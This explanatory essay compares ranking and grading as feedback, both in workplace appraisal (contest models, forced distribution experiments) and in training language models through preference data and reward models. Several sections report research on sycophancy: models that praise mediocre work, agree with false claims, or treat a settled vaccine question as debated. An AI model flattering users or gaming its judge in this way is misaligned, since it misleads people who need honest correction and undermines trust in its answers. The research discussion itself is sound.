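# Relative ranking and absolute grading as feedback for workers and AI models

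## Ranks, grades and pleasing the judge

Relative ranking and absolute grading are two ways of giving feedback on performance. A judge who ranks says only how an item compares with others, while a judge who grades scores each item separately against a scale or standard. Employers use both to appraise staff, and AI developers use both to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The judge may be a supervisor, a paid labeller, a user or another AI model.

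Workers and AI models can both benefit from pleasing the judge instead of doing better work. Workers flatter their supervisors, and chatbots praise mediocre essays and agree with false claims. Few researchers have directly tested whether ranking rewards this more than grading does. A clean test would change only the format of the feedback, keep the judge and the work the same, and measure flattery or unwarranted agreement. Most studies do only part of this, so it matters what each one varied and measured.

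### Four workers and four answers

A supervisor has four workers of nearly equal merit, who would score 81, 80, 80 and 79 on a perfect 100-point measure. If the firm wants grades from 1 to 5, she will probably give all four a 4. If the firm wants a ranking, she has to put someone first and someone last, and find some reason to place one of the 80s above the other. The ranking would look the same if the scores had been 95, 80, 60 and 30.

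A labeller, a person paid by a developer to judge a model's output, has the same problem with four nearly equal answers to one prompt (the request that a user types). On a scale from 1 to 7, the answers may all get a 6. In a comparison, the labeller has to pick a winner. The smallest unit of comparison is the pairwise preference, a judgment that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. Ranking four answers settles six such pairs, and choosing only the best settles three. Community Alignment, a public data set with annotators in five countries, consists of four-way comparisons. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) split them into pairs to compare them with older data sets of plain pairs.

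*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) describes a trade-off between rating and ranking. A rating shows how good an answer is, but it is hard to settle on for a complex task, such as writing a poem in Shakespearean style. A ranking is easier to obtain, but it doesn't show how much better one answer is than another, or whether the top answer is any good. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternatives shown, and that all of them may be wrong.

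Some ranking formats let the judge declare a tie. Bansal and colleagues allowed ties but dropped the tied pairs before training, because their method cannot learn from a pair without a winner. The remaining pairs are those in which the judge found some reason, good or bad, to prefer one answer.

Some employers use a forced distribution, a rule that fixes or caps the share of workers who may receive each rating. *Forced distribution rating systems and team collaboration* (Loberg, Nüesch and Foege, 2021) describes the best-known case, General Electric, where supervisors had to rate 20% of employees as top performers, 70% as average and 10% as poor. Such rules are meant to counter supervisors' leniency and their tendency to rate everyone near the middle. The alternative is free rating, in which supervisors may give any worker any rating.

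The bunching is easy to produce in a laboratory. Loberg and colleagues had a supervisor pay bonuses to three workers in each of ten rounds. Under the forced rule she had to pay 30, 15 and 0 euros; otherwise she could divide the 45 euros as she liked. When the workers sorted cards as a team, 58% of the freely chosen payments were exactly 15 euros. Even when each worker sorted cards alone and the supervisor could see who was faster, about 90% of the freely chosen payments were within 5 euros of an equal share. The four 4s in the example are therefore a fair guess at the grades a supervisor would give without a forced rule.

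### How feedback trains a language model

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of instructions with good responses. Feedback usually comes after that. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts, and judges rank or grade those answers. Since nobody can judge every answer the model will write, the developers use the judgments to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score.

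Developers can then use the scores in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In best-of-n, they leave the model as it is, generate n answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score.

Bansal and colleagues built a reward model from each kind of feedback. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI model, grade about 24,600 answers from 1 to 7 and compare about 46,500 pairs. They rescaled the grades to run from 0 to 1 and trained one reward model to predict them. They trained the other on the pairs using the standard Bradley-Terry approach, in which an answer's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two answers' scores. Both reward models take in one answer and return one number, but the first model's number is a predicted grade, while the second's is meaningful only when compared with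 its number for another answer.

Developers can also skip the separate reward model and let an AI judge score answers directly during training. The judge usually grades each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The criteria for a mathematics tutor might be a correct result, a clear derivation and no praise for a wrong attempt.

### Ingratiation, influence, gaming and sycophancy

Ingratiation is behaviour meant to make the judge like the person judged. Kacmar, Carlson and Bratton (2004), in *Situational and Dispositional Factors as Antecedents of Ingratiatory Behaviors in Organizational Settings*, divide it into flattery, agreement with the judge's opinions, favours and self-promotion. Self-promotion fits this definition less well, because people do it to look competent rather than to be liked.

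Influence activity is a wider term from economics. It covers any effort spent on raising the judge's assessment instead of on the organisation's goals, and ingratiation is one kind of it. de Janvry, He and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, give it an exact form. In their model a worker has two supervisors and a limited amount of time. She can do work that both supervisors value (X), work that only one of them assigns or sees (x₁ or x₂), or favours and flattery for one of them (u₁ or u₂). The organisation's gain and the first supervisor's assessment of her are then:

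- gain = X + x₁ + x₂
- assessment = αX + x₁ + u₁

Here α is the weight a supervisor puts on the common work. Making the supervisor's tea or collecting his children from school falls under u₁, which raises the assessment but adds nothing to the gain.

The hard case is x₁, extra effort on tasks that the boss sees. It is real work that has some value to the organisation, but it takes time from tasks that the boss does not see and that may matter more. When a worker stays late on the boss's favourite project, an observer cannot easily tell whether she is trying to please him or is simply diligent. In a field experiment with civil servants in rural China, de Janvry and colleagues found that those who knew which of their two supervisors would assess them put more effort into that supervisor's assignments. The researchers could not observe flattery directly and took no firm position on how common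 it was.

Gaming means raising a measured figure without improving what the figure stands for, and it does not require a judge with feelings. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in English health care, Bevan and Hood (2006) argue that government by targets rests on the assumptions that a part can stand for the whole and that gaming does not matter. A hospital with a waiting-time target might, for instance, change when the clock starts. Flattering a supervisor for a better rating is similar, but it works through a person's liking rather than a loophole in a measure.

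The corresponding term for language models is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising a user when correction or reserve is called for. Usage is not settled. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that two researchers changed their term to "agreeableness bias" between drafts, and it finds no clear line between sycophancy and personalization, the legitimate fitting of answers to a user. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) offers a usable test, under which politeness, warmth, fitting empathy and sincere agreement count as sycophancy only when they compromise independent judgment or replace a correction the user needed.

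### Warranted and inappropriate agreement

When a model echoes a user's claim, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) classes this as genuine agreement if the claim is true and sycophantic agreement if it is false. A measure that counts all agreement as sycophancy would give a better score to a model that merely disagreed more often, even with true claims.

Many claims are neither plainly true nor plainly false, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues use seven labels, including "contested" (remote work is more productive), "unsupported" (turmeric cures arthritis) and "unverifiable" (my boss yelled at me today). They define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, and they also count a strong challenge to a valid claim as an error, which they call inappropriate pushback. Two of their worked examples show how much context matters. In one, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the model replies that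 the picture is complex and still debated. The reply is sycophantic because it treats a settled question as open, even though the model never agrees with the user. In the other, a user's daughter fell ill after a landlord ignored black mould, and the user plans to ruin the landlord's ratings from several accounts. The model should sympathize with the family without going along with the fake reviews. An AI grader using these labels matched the human verdict on about 92% of 299 test items.

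Praise needs yet another yardstick. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, compare a five-year-old and an engineer who each solve a simple sum. Strong encouragement suits the child and is out of place for the engineer. They therefore estimate how much praise the context warrants, which rises as a contribution exceeds what one would expect of that person, and they count only the surplus:

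- excess praise = observed praise − warranted praise, or zero if the result is negative

By this measure, 15.1% of responses from GPT-5.4 and 12.0% from Claude Sonnet 4.6, both models from earlier in 2026, contained excessive praise. Sonnet's rate was 41.9% when users offered moral reasoning and 0.3% when they answered chemistry questions, so flattery was concentrated where quality is hardest to check. What counts as excessive is partly a matter of taste. Two experienced schoolteachers who labelled responses for excessive praise agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

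Research on workers defines ingratiation by its aim, so a deserved compliment is still ingratiation if the worker gives it to get a better rating. Research on models defines sycophancy by whether the response was warranted, which researchers can decide without knowing what went on inside the model. They may still want to know why the model responded as it did. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues that two models with the same sycophancy score can fail for different reasons, and that a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. Both literatures include the case that the term u₁ captures, in which the judge's score rises without any increase in the value of the work.

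A worker tries to please the person who judges him, whereas a sycophantic model pleases the user, who may not be the judge. Voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, write the prompts and pick the winners, so they are both user and judge. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF, a data set from the AI company Anthropic, chose answers as if they had written the requests. An AI judge with a rubric is not the user. Lambert, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, given the risk of sycophancy. A model learns from feedback to please users only to the extent that the judge shares, imitates or favours the user's wish to hear agreement.

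### Where a format can be relative

"Ranking" and "grading" can each refer to the question put to the judge, the way judgments become scores, or the way scores become rewards. These are separate choices. Suppose the supervisor grades her four workers and gives each a 4, and the personnel department then fits the grades to a curve with one top and one bottom place. The question was absolute but the final score is relative, and someone has to break the ties using information that isn't in the grades. Or suppose the department leaves the grades alone but has money for only one promotion. The question and the scores are then both absolute, but the workers still compete for the promotion. A firm may also do the reverse, collecting rankings and then giving everybody the same raise.

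Most real arrangements are mixtures of this sort.

| Arrangement | Question to the judge | From judgments to scores | From scores to rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced rule in Loberg and colleagues | Relative: put three workers in order | Relative: the place is the score | Relative: 30, 15 and 0 euros |
| Grades fitted to a curve | Absolute: grade each worker | Relative: adjust the grades to quotas | Relative: bonus by final category |
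| Graded answers in Bansal and colleagues | Absolute: grade each answer from 1 to 7 | Absolute: predict the grade | Relative: keep the best of n answers |
| Ratings turned into pairs, in Lambert | Absolute: rate each answer | Relative: pair the top answer with a lower one | Relative: favour the winner of the pair |
| Rubric training in Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Absolute: score each answer by a rubric | Absolute: use the judge's score | Relative: measure it against the average for the same prompt |

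Converting feedback from one form to another can change the result. Bansal and colleagues turned ratings into rankings by checking which of two answers had the higher grade, and asked other human judges to compare the same answers directly. The two results disagreed in 58% of comparisons, and in 59.4% when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge. Rankings derived from grades are therefore a poor substitute for direct comparisons. Conversion can also discard information. Lambert describes early training data in which labellers marked on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one answer, and developers reduced this to a win or loss before training the reward model.

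Such mixtures limit what an experiment can show about ranking itself. In the study by Loberg and colleagues, the free supervisors still divided a fixed pool, so giving one worker an extra euro left a euro less for the others. Workers therefore competed under both rules, and the comparison isolates the effect of making the spread compulsory. The study measured speed, knowledge sharing and perceived fairness, but not ingratiation. The baseline in *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution*, an earlier laboratory experiment, comes closer to absolute grading because supervisors could rate each worker without restriction, and each worker's bonus depended on that rating.

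## The argument that ranking rewards pleasing the judge

When a supervisor has to rank two equally good workers, how much she likes each of them may decide the order. The general argument against ranking builds on this case and makes six claims:

- A judge's favour departs from merit.
- The people or models she judges can learn what pleases her.
- A ranking pays for any margin over a rival, however small.
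- Comparing workers or answers side by side makes irrelevant differences count for more.
- Grading does not have these features.
- Workers and models respond to feedback in the same way.

Economists have modelled most of these claims since about 1980, with firms in mind. Their models support some of them and undercut others.

### Favour and discretion

A supervisor's liking for her workers depends only partly on merit, so they can please her in ways other than working well. If it depended on merit alone, it would hardly matter whether she ranked or graded them. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, point out that ranking removes a supervisor's bias if it affects all her workers alike. If she overrates everybody by five points, her grades are wrong but her ranking is still right. Ranking does not remove favour that differs from worker to worker, which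 is the kind flattery produces.

In *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, Milgrom (1988) traces the problem to discretion. When changing jobs is costly, managers' decisions can leave employees better or worse off, and contracts usually fail to compensate them. Employees therefore waste time trying to influence those decisions. Milgrom's remedy is to limit discretion, especially over decisions that matter a lot to individual employees but little to the organisation. Choosing which of two equal workers ranks first is such a decision, since one of them gains a bonus and the firm gains nothing. By this reasoning, a firm that makes supervisors rank near equals gives those workers a reason to lobby. But free grading gives supervisors even more discretion, because they also decide how many workers get the top grade. Milgrom's argument therefore counts against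 subjective appraisal in general, not only ranking.

To please a judge, workers also need to know who the judge is. In the field experiment with Chinese civil servants, some officials did not know which of their two supervisors would assess them. According to VoxDev's *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (2022), the assessing supervisor gave scores 0.22 points higher than the other supervisor, on a scale from 1 to 7, when officials knew who would assess them, but only 0.02 points higher when they did not. Hiding the judge's identity works less well against tastes that most judges share, since a worker can compliment both supervisors. The officials received grades, so people court a judge's favour even without ranking, although here a good grade could help to win a sought-after permanent post.

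### A contest with influence in it

Lazear and Rosen wanted to explain why firms pay people by rank. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day she becomes president, although her skills have not tripled. They treat the president's salary as a prize that makes people in junior positions work harder. In their model, two workers each choose how much to invest in their skills, luck raises or lowers each worker's output, and whoever produces more wins the larger of two fixed prizes, regardless of the margin.

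The model contains no flattery, but one extra term puts it in. Let the judge's assessment of each worker be:

- assessment = e + k × u + noise

Here e is effort, u is influence such as flattery, and k is the number of points the judge adds for each unit of influence. The noise covers luck and errors of judgment.

A worker wins if her lead in e + k × u is larger than any advantage the noise gives her rival. A little more effort changes the result only if the contest would otherwise have been almost tied. In equilibrium two identical workers make the same choices, so the chance of a near tie depends on how often their noise almost cancels out. The exact measure is the density at zero of the difference between the two noise terms, written g(0). If W is the gap between the prizes, and b is the pay per point under a grade, one more unit brings a worker:

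- under ranking: W × g(0) for effort and k × W × g(0) for influence
- under grading: b for effort and k × b for influence

Influence earns k times as much as effort in both cases.

Suppose W is €500, k is 0.5, and each worker's noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. Then g(0) is about 0.28, so a unit of effort is worth €141 to a worker and a unit of influence €71. Suppose also that e units of effort cost her 50e² euros and u units of influence cost her 50u² euros. She adds each until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at 1.41 units of effort and 0.71 units of influence. A firm that paid €141 per point of a grade would get the same amounts of both.

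Whenever b equals W × g(0), workers face the same returns under both formats and make the same choices, whatever the shape of their costs. With quadratic costs, the ratio of flattery to effort also stays the same when one format pays more than the other, so halving the prize gap would halve both flattery and effort. With other cost curves, the ratio can depend on the strength of the incentive. For example, if a worker can give only so many compliments a week before they lose their effect, a weak incentive may be enough to make the worker give all of them, and a stronger one will add only work.

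The format therefore changes the balance between working and pleasing the judge only if it changes k, changes the strength of the incentive, or lets workers gain by harming each other.

In theory, either format can give the stronger incentive. A noisier judge weakens the incentive from a ranking. If the standard deviation is two points instead of one, the €141 falls to €71, while a grade still pays b per point. Green and Rahmani (2021), in *The implications of rating systems on workforce performance*, compare a system that gives high ratings to a fixed share of workers with one that gives them to everybody above a threshold. The US Army uses a fixed share, giving the top rating to at most 49% of its commissioned officers. In their model, the threshold can produce better performance when the group is small or effort is easy for workers, and the fixed share does better otherwise. Workers in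 the model cannot flatter the judge, but if flattery rises and falls with effort, neither system will always produce more flattery.

The formats do differ in who bears the cost of flattery. In the contest, each worker spends about €25 on flattery, but the effects cancel out and each still has an even chance of winning. Under the grade, the same amount of flattery raises each assessment by 0.35 points and earns each worker about €50 from the firm. An agreement to stop flattering would therefore benefit ranked workers but hurt graded ones. This may be one reason people resent flattery more in a contest, but it does not mean a contest produces more of it.

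### Narrow margins and irrelevant differences

Ranking does pay for narrow wins. If only one of two equal workers flatters the judge and gains 0.35 points by it, her chance of winning rises from 50% to about 60%, which is worth €49. If her rival's work is three points better than hers, the same flattery raises her chance from 1.7% to 3.1%, which is worth €7. Under grading, she would gain €50 in either case. Ranking therefore rewards flattery mainly among near equals, where a wrong choice costs the firm least. Effort also earns little in a lopsided contest.

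A pass mark also rewards narrow wins. Lazear and Rosen note that a firm could give the higher prize to anyone who beats a fixed standard, and that trying to beat a standard has the same incentive effects as trying to beat a rival. A standard can even give the stronger incentive, because only the worker's own noise affects the result. For a worker who expects to land exactly on the mark, the density is 0.40, compared with 0.28 against a rival. The €500 prize then makes a unit of effort worth €199 and a unit of influence worth €100. A worker on the border of "meets expectations" therefore has at least as much reason to flatter as one who is level with a rival.

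If comparison magnifies irrelevant differences, as the argument claims, it raises k. A warmer tone may decide a close comparison, even though the judge might have ignored it when grading. If k rose from 0.5 to 0.8, flattery in the contest would rise from 0.71 to 1.13 units, and effort would not change.

But seeing answers side by side also helps a judge notice real differences, such as a mistake she might miss without seeing an answer that avoids it. If comparison increases her sensitivity to merit more than her sensitivity to charm, k falls. Algebra can't show which effect is larger, so researchers would have to test this in experiments on judges.

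### Conformity without a rival

Prendergast (1993) shows in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* that workers have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the firm evaluates them subjectively. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the mechanism. Suppose a boss wants to know some quantity, such as the cost of a repair. An employee can investigate and estimate it well, while the boss has only a rough guess. If nobody will ever learn the true cost, she can check the employee's diligence only by comparing his estimate with hers, so she pays him more the closer they are.

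This works as long as the employee doesn't know her guess. His best plan is then to look for the true figure, since her guess is probably close to it. But suppose he finds that the repair will cost €120,000 and hears that the boss expects €100,000. He would lose money by reporting his own figure, so he has a reason to report hers, which tells her nothing new. He also has a reason to spend his time finding out what she thinks instead of studying the repair. The boss is grading a single report against her own opinion, with no rival report to compare it with.

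Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay than to lose honest reports. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. According to the post on Overcoming Bias, a boss in Prendergast's model should hide her opinion until the report is in, but real bosses with yes-men usually make their views plain. They may want to show dominance, or their own superiors may judge them by whether their staff agree with them. If so, part of the conformity in firms comes from bosses who want it, and changing the appraisal format would not remove that part.

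Competition can also produce yes-men. Nyman and Cummins (2007), in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, model employees who compete for promotion and use private information to make an investment decision. The employees lean too far towards the supervisor's prior view when she holds it strongly and little information arrives afterwards. The remedies listed include replacing the tournament with individual contracts, which fits the case against ranking, and increasing the pay rise that comes with promotion. A larger prize makes employees more independent in this model, whereas in the simple contest it would increase both flattery and effort. The effect of competition on conformity therefore depends on what the judge will learn later, which a fixed k does not capture.

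### Harming a rival

In a contest, unlike under separate grades, workers can win by making somebody else do worse. Lazear, who studied this in a later paper, defines sabotage as any costly action by which one worker reduces another's output. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) quote this definition in their survey of the field, *Sabotage in Contests*. In the numerical example, taking a point off the rival's assessment is worth exactly as much as adding a point to one's own.

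| What one more unit earns a worker | Ranking, €500 prize gap | Grade, €141 per point | Pass mark, €500 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | €141 | €141 | €199 |
| Influence, with k = 0.5 | €71 | €71 | €100 |
| Harm to a rival's assessment | €141 | €0 | €0 |

Much sabotage has nothing to do with pleasing the judge. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite an engineer's account of Microsoft, where staff under a relative review system withheld information from colleagues to keep them from getting ahead. Laboratory experiments have also found sabotage in contests. But some harm to rivals works by changing the judge's opinion of them. A worker who tells the supervisor that a colleague takes credit for other people's ideas lowers the supervisor's opinion of the colleague without affecting the colleague's output. This moves the worker up in a ranking, but it doesn't raise the worker's own score under separate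 grades unless it also makes the worker look loyal. Ranking therefore rewards this influence activity even if k is the same in both formats.

Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argues that narrowing pay differences somewhat is efficient among workers who compete with each other, because it reduces uncooperative behaviour. But a smaller prize gap also weakens the reason to work. In the example, cutting the gap from €500 to €250 halves the return to effort as well as to flattery and sabotage.

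Rivalry may also restrain flatterers. Chowdhury and Gürtler suggest that if one employee keeps lobbying the boss for a promotion, the others may start to sabotage him, which could discourage the lobbying. When employees are graded separately, his colleagues have less reason to sabotage him, because his high grade takes nothing away from them.

### The case for ranking

When there is no limit on the number of 5s, a supervisor can give one to a flatterer without lowering anyone else's grade. She may even give everybody a 5 to avoid awkward conversations. If only one worker can get a 5, giving it to the flatterer as a favour denies it to a better worker, who may complain, so she may hesitate.

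Letina, Liu and Netzer (2020), in *Delegating performance evaluation*, prove the point about leniency in a model where a firm relies on a reviewer who sees how hard each worker has tried. She cares about both the firm and the workers, but the firm doesn't know how much she cares about each. If total pay depended on her report, a soft-hearted reviewer would exaggerate the workers' performance to raise it, and one who cared mostly about the firm would understate it to save money. The firm therefore has to fix the total in advance. It also has to limit how she can divide the money, since a soft-hearted reviewer would otherwise pay everyone the same regardless of effort. The best the firm can do is set a list of prizes and let her decide only who gets which.

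The best list of prizes gives all workers the same amount except one, who gets nothing, which is much gentler than winner-takes-all. With four workers, three get the same bonus, and if all four have worked hard enough, chance decides who goes without. Letina and colleagues accept that this looks unfair, but argue that a reviewer who could reward everyone might do so whether or not they worked.

The argument by Letina and colleagues works better against leniency than against flattery. The reviewer in their model cares equally about every worker, so nobody can win her over, and the model leaves out favouritism, sabotage and collusion. If four people have done well and one must go without a reward, a real supervisor doesn't draw lots to decide who. Each of the four has a reason to make sure it is somebody else, and a little flattery may be enough.

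Leniency towards everyone also makes flattery pointless. If all the workers get a 4 whatever they do, neither compliments nor good work improves their rating. Free rating might therefore produce less flattery than a forced distribution simply because it gives weaker incentives of every kind. An experiment that found more flattery under ranking would also have to measure effort, to see whether the ratio of flattery to effort had changed.

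Malcomson and Fairburn argue in *Performance, Promotion, and the Peter Principle* that managers have less incentive to give in to influence when they reward people with promotions instead of bonuses. A plausible reason is that bonuses come out of the firm's money, whereas a manager who promotes a flatterer may have to work with a weak deputy. Firms can also reduce what workers gain from a supervisor's favour. According to Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, firms do this by tying pay less closely to performance and allocating rewards by bureaucratic rules, partly because monitoring supervisors directly can itself create yes-men.

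Another argument for ranking is that it can be easier to see who is better than to measure how much each person produces. Lazear and Rosen expect firms to use contests in those cases. They contrast executives, who compete for promotion, with salespeople, whose sales are easy to count and who typically earn piece rates. This pattern complicates comparisons between real firms, because work that is hard to measure also leaves the most room for charm. Executives might flatter more than salespeople even if ranking had no effect on flattery.

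### Where models differ from workers

The contest assumes that people know what they want and choose how to get it, but training can teach a model to flatter even if the model wants nothing. Suppose a model writes two equally correct answers to a prompt, and one opens with a compliment. If labellers value the compliment at 0.35 points, and their judgments are as noisy as in the example, the flattering answer will win about 60% of comparisons. Training on the winners then makes such openings more likely. Training on grades would also favour them, because the flattering answer would score 0.35 points higher on average.

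An employee can learn that one boss likes to hear about her garden, but a model trained on the judgments of many labellers mostly learns the tastes they share, because one labeller's unusual taste has little effect on the total. Training by trial and reward can also reinforce only answers that the model already produces occasionally, because judges cannot reward an answer they never see.

Trying to influence the judge also takes less away from a model's work than from a worker's. A worker who spends an hour making her supervisor's tea loses an hour of work, which limits how much of this she will choose to do. A model can add a compliment to the start of an answer in one sentence and leave out almost nothing else. This shifts the mix of work and flattery towards flattery under both ranking and grading, so a model could flatter more than a worker would for reasons unrelated to the feedback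 format.

The clearest disadvantage of ranking workers is that they can gain by harming their colleagues. Developers can train models specifically to beat a rival, but ordinary preference training does not create this incentive. When a judge compares several answers to one prompt, the model has usually written each one without seeing the others, so it cannot raise one answer's rank by sabotaging the others.

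Some of the advantages also disappear. A labeller has no reason to be lenient with an answer out of concern for its career. If she picks the flattering answer, there is no colleague who loses out and might complain, and she won't have to work with the result, as a manager who promotes the wrong person would. Workers can also leave for a firm with a different evaluation system, but an AI model can't choose how it is evaluated. In Green and Rahmani's model, high-ability workers prefer absolute standards and low-ability workers prefer relative ones, so two firms with different systems may end up with different people. Two copies of the same AI model can receive different kinds of feedback on the same prompts, which makes it easier to test whether a labeller who compares answers gives flattery more weight than one who grades them.

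## Forced distribution compared with free ratings at work

Researchers have also tested rating rules on people in laboratory experiments, making some supervisors spread their ratings and leaving others free to choose. Forced distribution made people faster at simple tasks they did alone, but it made teams slower and less willing to share what they knew. In one experiment on creative work, it made supervisors' ratings depend less on creativity and more on good prose and gaming.

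None of these experiments reports how much workers flattered their supervisors. Most of the evidence is about effort, withheld help, sabotage and stress, which may or may not be correlated with flattery.

### Working alone and working in a team

In *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution*, productivity was about 6% to 12% higher when supervisors had to differentiate their grades. The gain was less clear among participants who had already worked under free rating. Supervisors who differentiated by choice also got more output in later rounds, so part of the gain may come from unequal bonuses, which a supervisor can give without a quota. When workers could easily sabotage each other, forced distribution did more harm than good.

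Loberg and colleagues ran three experiments with participants from a large German university. Each experiment had 20 groups, and roles and rating rules were assigned at random. In the two card-sorting experiments, one on solo work and one on teamwork, the supervisor earned €1 for every minute the workers finished ahead of a 20-minute limit, so she had a reason to reward speed. Everyone received a €12 fee plus their earnings from one of the ten rounds, drawn at random at the end.

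The third experiment tested whether workers would share information. In one round they had to work out the population of Brazil in 2016. All three workers knew that Germany had 83 million people. Each of them also had one fact that the others lacked:

- Germany had 36 million more people than Spain.
- Egypt had 49 million more people than Spain.
- Brazil had 112 million more people than Egypt.

Together these facts give the correct answer, 208 million, and no worker could calculate it alone. The workers could exchange facts in a chatroom that the supervisor could not read. She saw only their answers and the correct one, then divided €60 among the workers. Under the forced rule she had to pay one worker €40, another €20 and the third nothing.

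| Average result in Loberg and colleagues | Free division | Forced rule |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sort cards alone | 314 seconds | 274 seconds |
| Time to sort cards as a team | 395 seconds | 472 seconds |
| Error in the answers | 8.1% | 20.6% |
| Words each worker wrote per round | 62.9 | 40.5 |
| Statements about the task | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Informal statements | 2.5 | 1.8 |

Under the forced rule, solo workers needed 13% less time and made no more mistakes, while teams needed 19% more time. In the third experiment, workers wrote about a third less and gave much worse answers.

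Workers had a reason to hold back information under the forced rule. If all three shared their facts, they would all give the right answer, and the supervisor would still have to pay one of them €40 and another nothing. A worker who read the others' facts but kept his own to himself could be the only one with the right answer. Under free division, the supervisor could pay three correct workers €20 each, and 70% of the free payments were exactly €20.

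Loberg and colleagues conclude that the forced rule reduced talk about the task but did not affect informal talk. The second conclusion is doubtful, because informal statements fell by more than a quarter and an experiment with only 20 groups could not distinguish a fall of that size from chance. The rule may have made workers less friendly as well as less helpful.

Workers also judged the forced rule differently depending on the task. On a five-point scale, card-sorting teams rated the fairness of their bonuses 4.04 on average under free division and 3.22 under the forced rule. Solo workers' averages were 3.62 and 3.28, a difference that could easily be chance. Teams apparently found the forced rule less fair than free division because people who finish a job together expect equal shares.

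These experiments gave workers little opportunity to please the supervisor. In the third experiment, workers could not flatter her because they were anonymous and could not send her messages. In the card-sorting experiments, she sat in the same room but had to stay silent, and when people worked alone she could see who was fastest. She could more easily show favouritism when people worked in teams, because only the team's time was recorded and the forced rule still required her to rank the members.

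The forced rule also made bonuses more unequal. Among solo workers, the standard deviation of bonuses within a group was €15 under the forced rule, compared with only about €4 when bonuses could be set freely. Workers therefore had much more to gain from being ranked first, whether through speed or charm. The experiments cannot separate the effect of ranking from the effect of larger differences in pay. Separating them would require a comparison group that could earn equally large bonuses for meeting a fixed standard, such as sorting the cards in under five minutes.

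### Ratings of creative work

Supervisors have to judge creativity themselves, whereas they can time a task like card sorting. In *Forced rating systems from employee and supervisor perspectives*, Cardinaels and Feichter (2021) had workers do a creative task in a laboratory while supervisors rated them under forced or free rules. Forced ratings didn't change the workers' effort or performance, but they caused more stress, as measured by questionnaires and biomarkers (measurable signs of stress in the body). Under stress, extra effort improved creativity less.

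The forced ratings also followed creativity less closely and depended more on eloquent writing and strategic gaming, which were unrelated to how creative the work was. Eloquence was a distractor feature here, a trait that is irrelevant to the criterion but may sway the judge. Among the experiments on forced distribution, this one most directly supports the argument that ranking rewards the wrong things.

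The result has two possible explanations. First, the rule may have changed what the supervisors valued. Because they had to separate similar pieces of work, they may have looked for reasons to rank one above another and settled on better prose. In the contest model, this would mean that k increased.

The second is that their values stayed the same and the rule made small differences count. Suppose a supervisor reads three pieces and gives a point of eloquence half the weight of a point of creativity:

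| Piece | Creativity | Eloquence | Overall impression | Free rating | Forced place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 9 | High | First |
| B | 5 | 4 | 7 | Middle | Second |
| C | 5 | 2 | 6 | Middle | Third |

Her free ratings match creativity exactly, because she treats the small difference in eloquence between B and C as unimportant. The forced rule makes her separate them, which she can do only by eloquence. Eloquence therefore determines who comes second, even though she cares no more about it than before.

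The explanations suggest different remedies. If small differences are the problem, a firm can allow ties. But if comparing people changes what supervisors value, ties will help only when workers are nearly equal, and supervisors will still give too much weight to eloquence in other cases.

An additional online experiment by Cardinaels and Feichter confirmed that forced ratings work differently when supervisors have objective measures of performance. This fits the faster card sorting, where timing the workers would show who deserved the top bonus. Forced distribution seems most useful where supervisors have the least discretion and flattery would therefore have the least effect anyway.

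The experiment shows that gaming counted for more under forced ratings, but not that workers gamed more. To game more, workers would have to notice what their supervisor rewarded and change their behaviour, which they have years to do in a job.

Ingratiation is also different from gaming and good prose. Eloquent workers may win higher ratings from a supervisor who dislikes them. Researchers could test for ingratiation directly by letting workers message their supervisor before the ratings, changing only the rating rule, and counting the compliments. They would also need to measure effort and keep bonus differences the same under both rules.

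### The survivors of "rank and yank"

Some firms dismiss the people they rank lowest, a practice nicknamed "rank and yank". General Electric did this with its bottom 10% in the 1980s. *The hidden cost of firing your lowest performers* (Miller, 2026) cites estimates that 20% to 30% of US companies have used such systems. It also reports on Eric Cardella, Tamar Kugler and Kyle Mao's study of the people who keep their jobs, published in the *Journal of Economic Psychology*.

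In the first of their two experiments, 194 university students had five minutes to type as many book identification numbers (ISBNs) as they could. The researchers divided them into three groups. Everyone in the first group went on to a second stage, only the better-performing half of the second group did, and half of the third group did regardless of performance. The first two groups competed for the same bonus, so the main difference between them was the threat of removal.

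People under this threat completed about 21.5% more entries and were no less accurate. In the second stage, the remaining participants played games for money. The researchers compared the survivors of the ranking with the better half of the group that had faced no threat. The survivors:

- gave away less of a $12 pot
- contributed less to a shared account
- entrusted less money to a partner, and returned less when a partner trusted them
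- took more from a partner when this raised their own payout

People who survived a random cut behaved more like those who faced no threat. The researchers conclude that competing to survive made people less generous, and that seeing others leave was not enough to do so. This is plausible, but the threat may also have changed who finished in the top half. If it motivated selfish people more than generous ones, the survivors would have been more selfish from the start.

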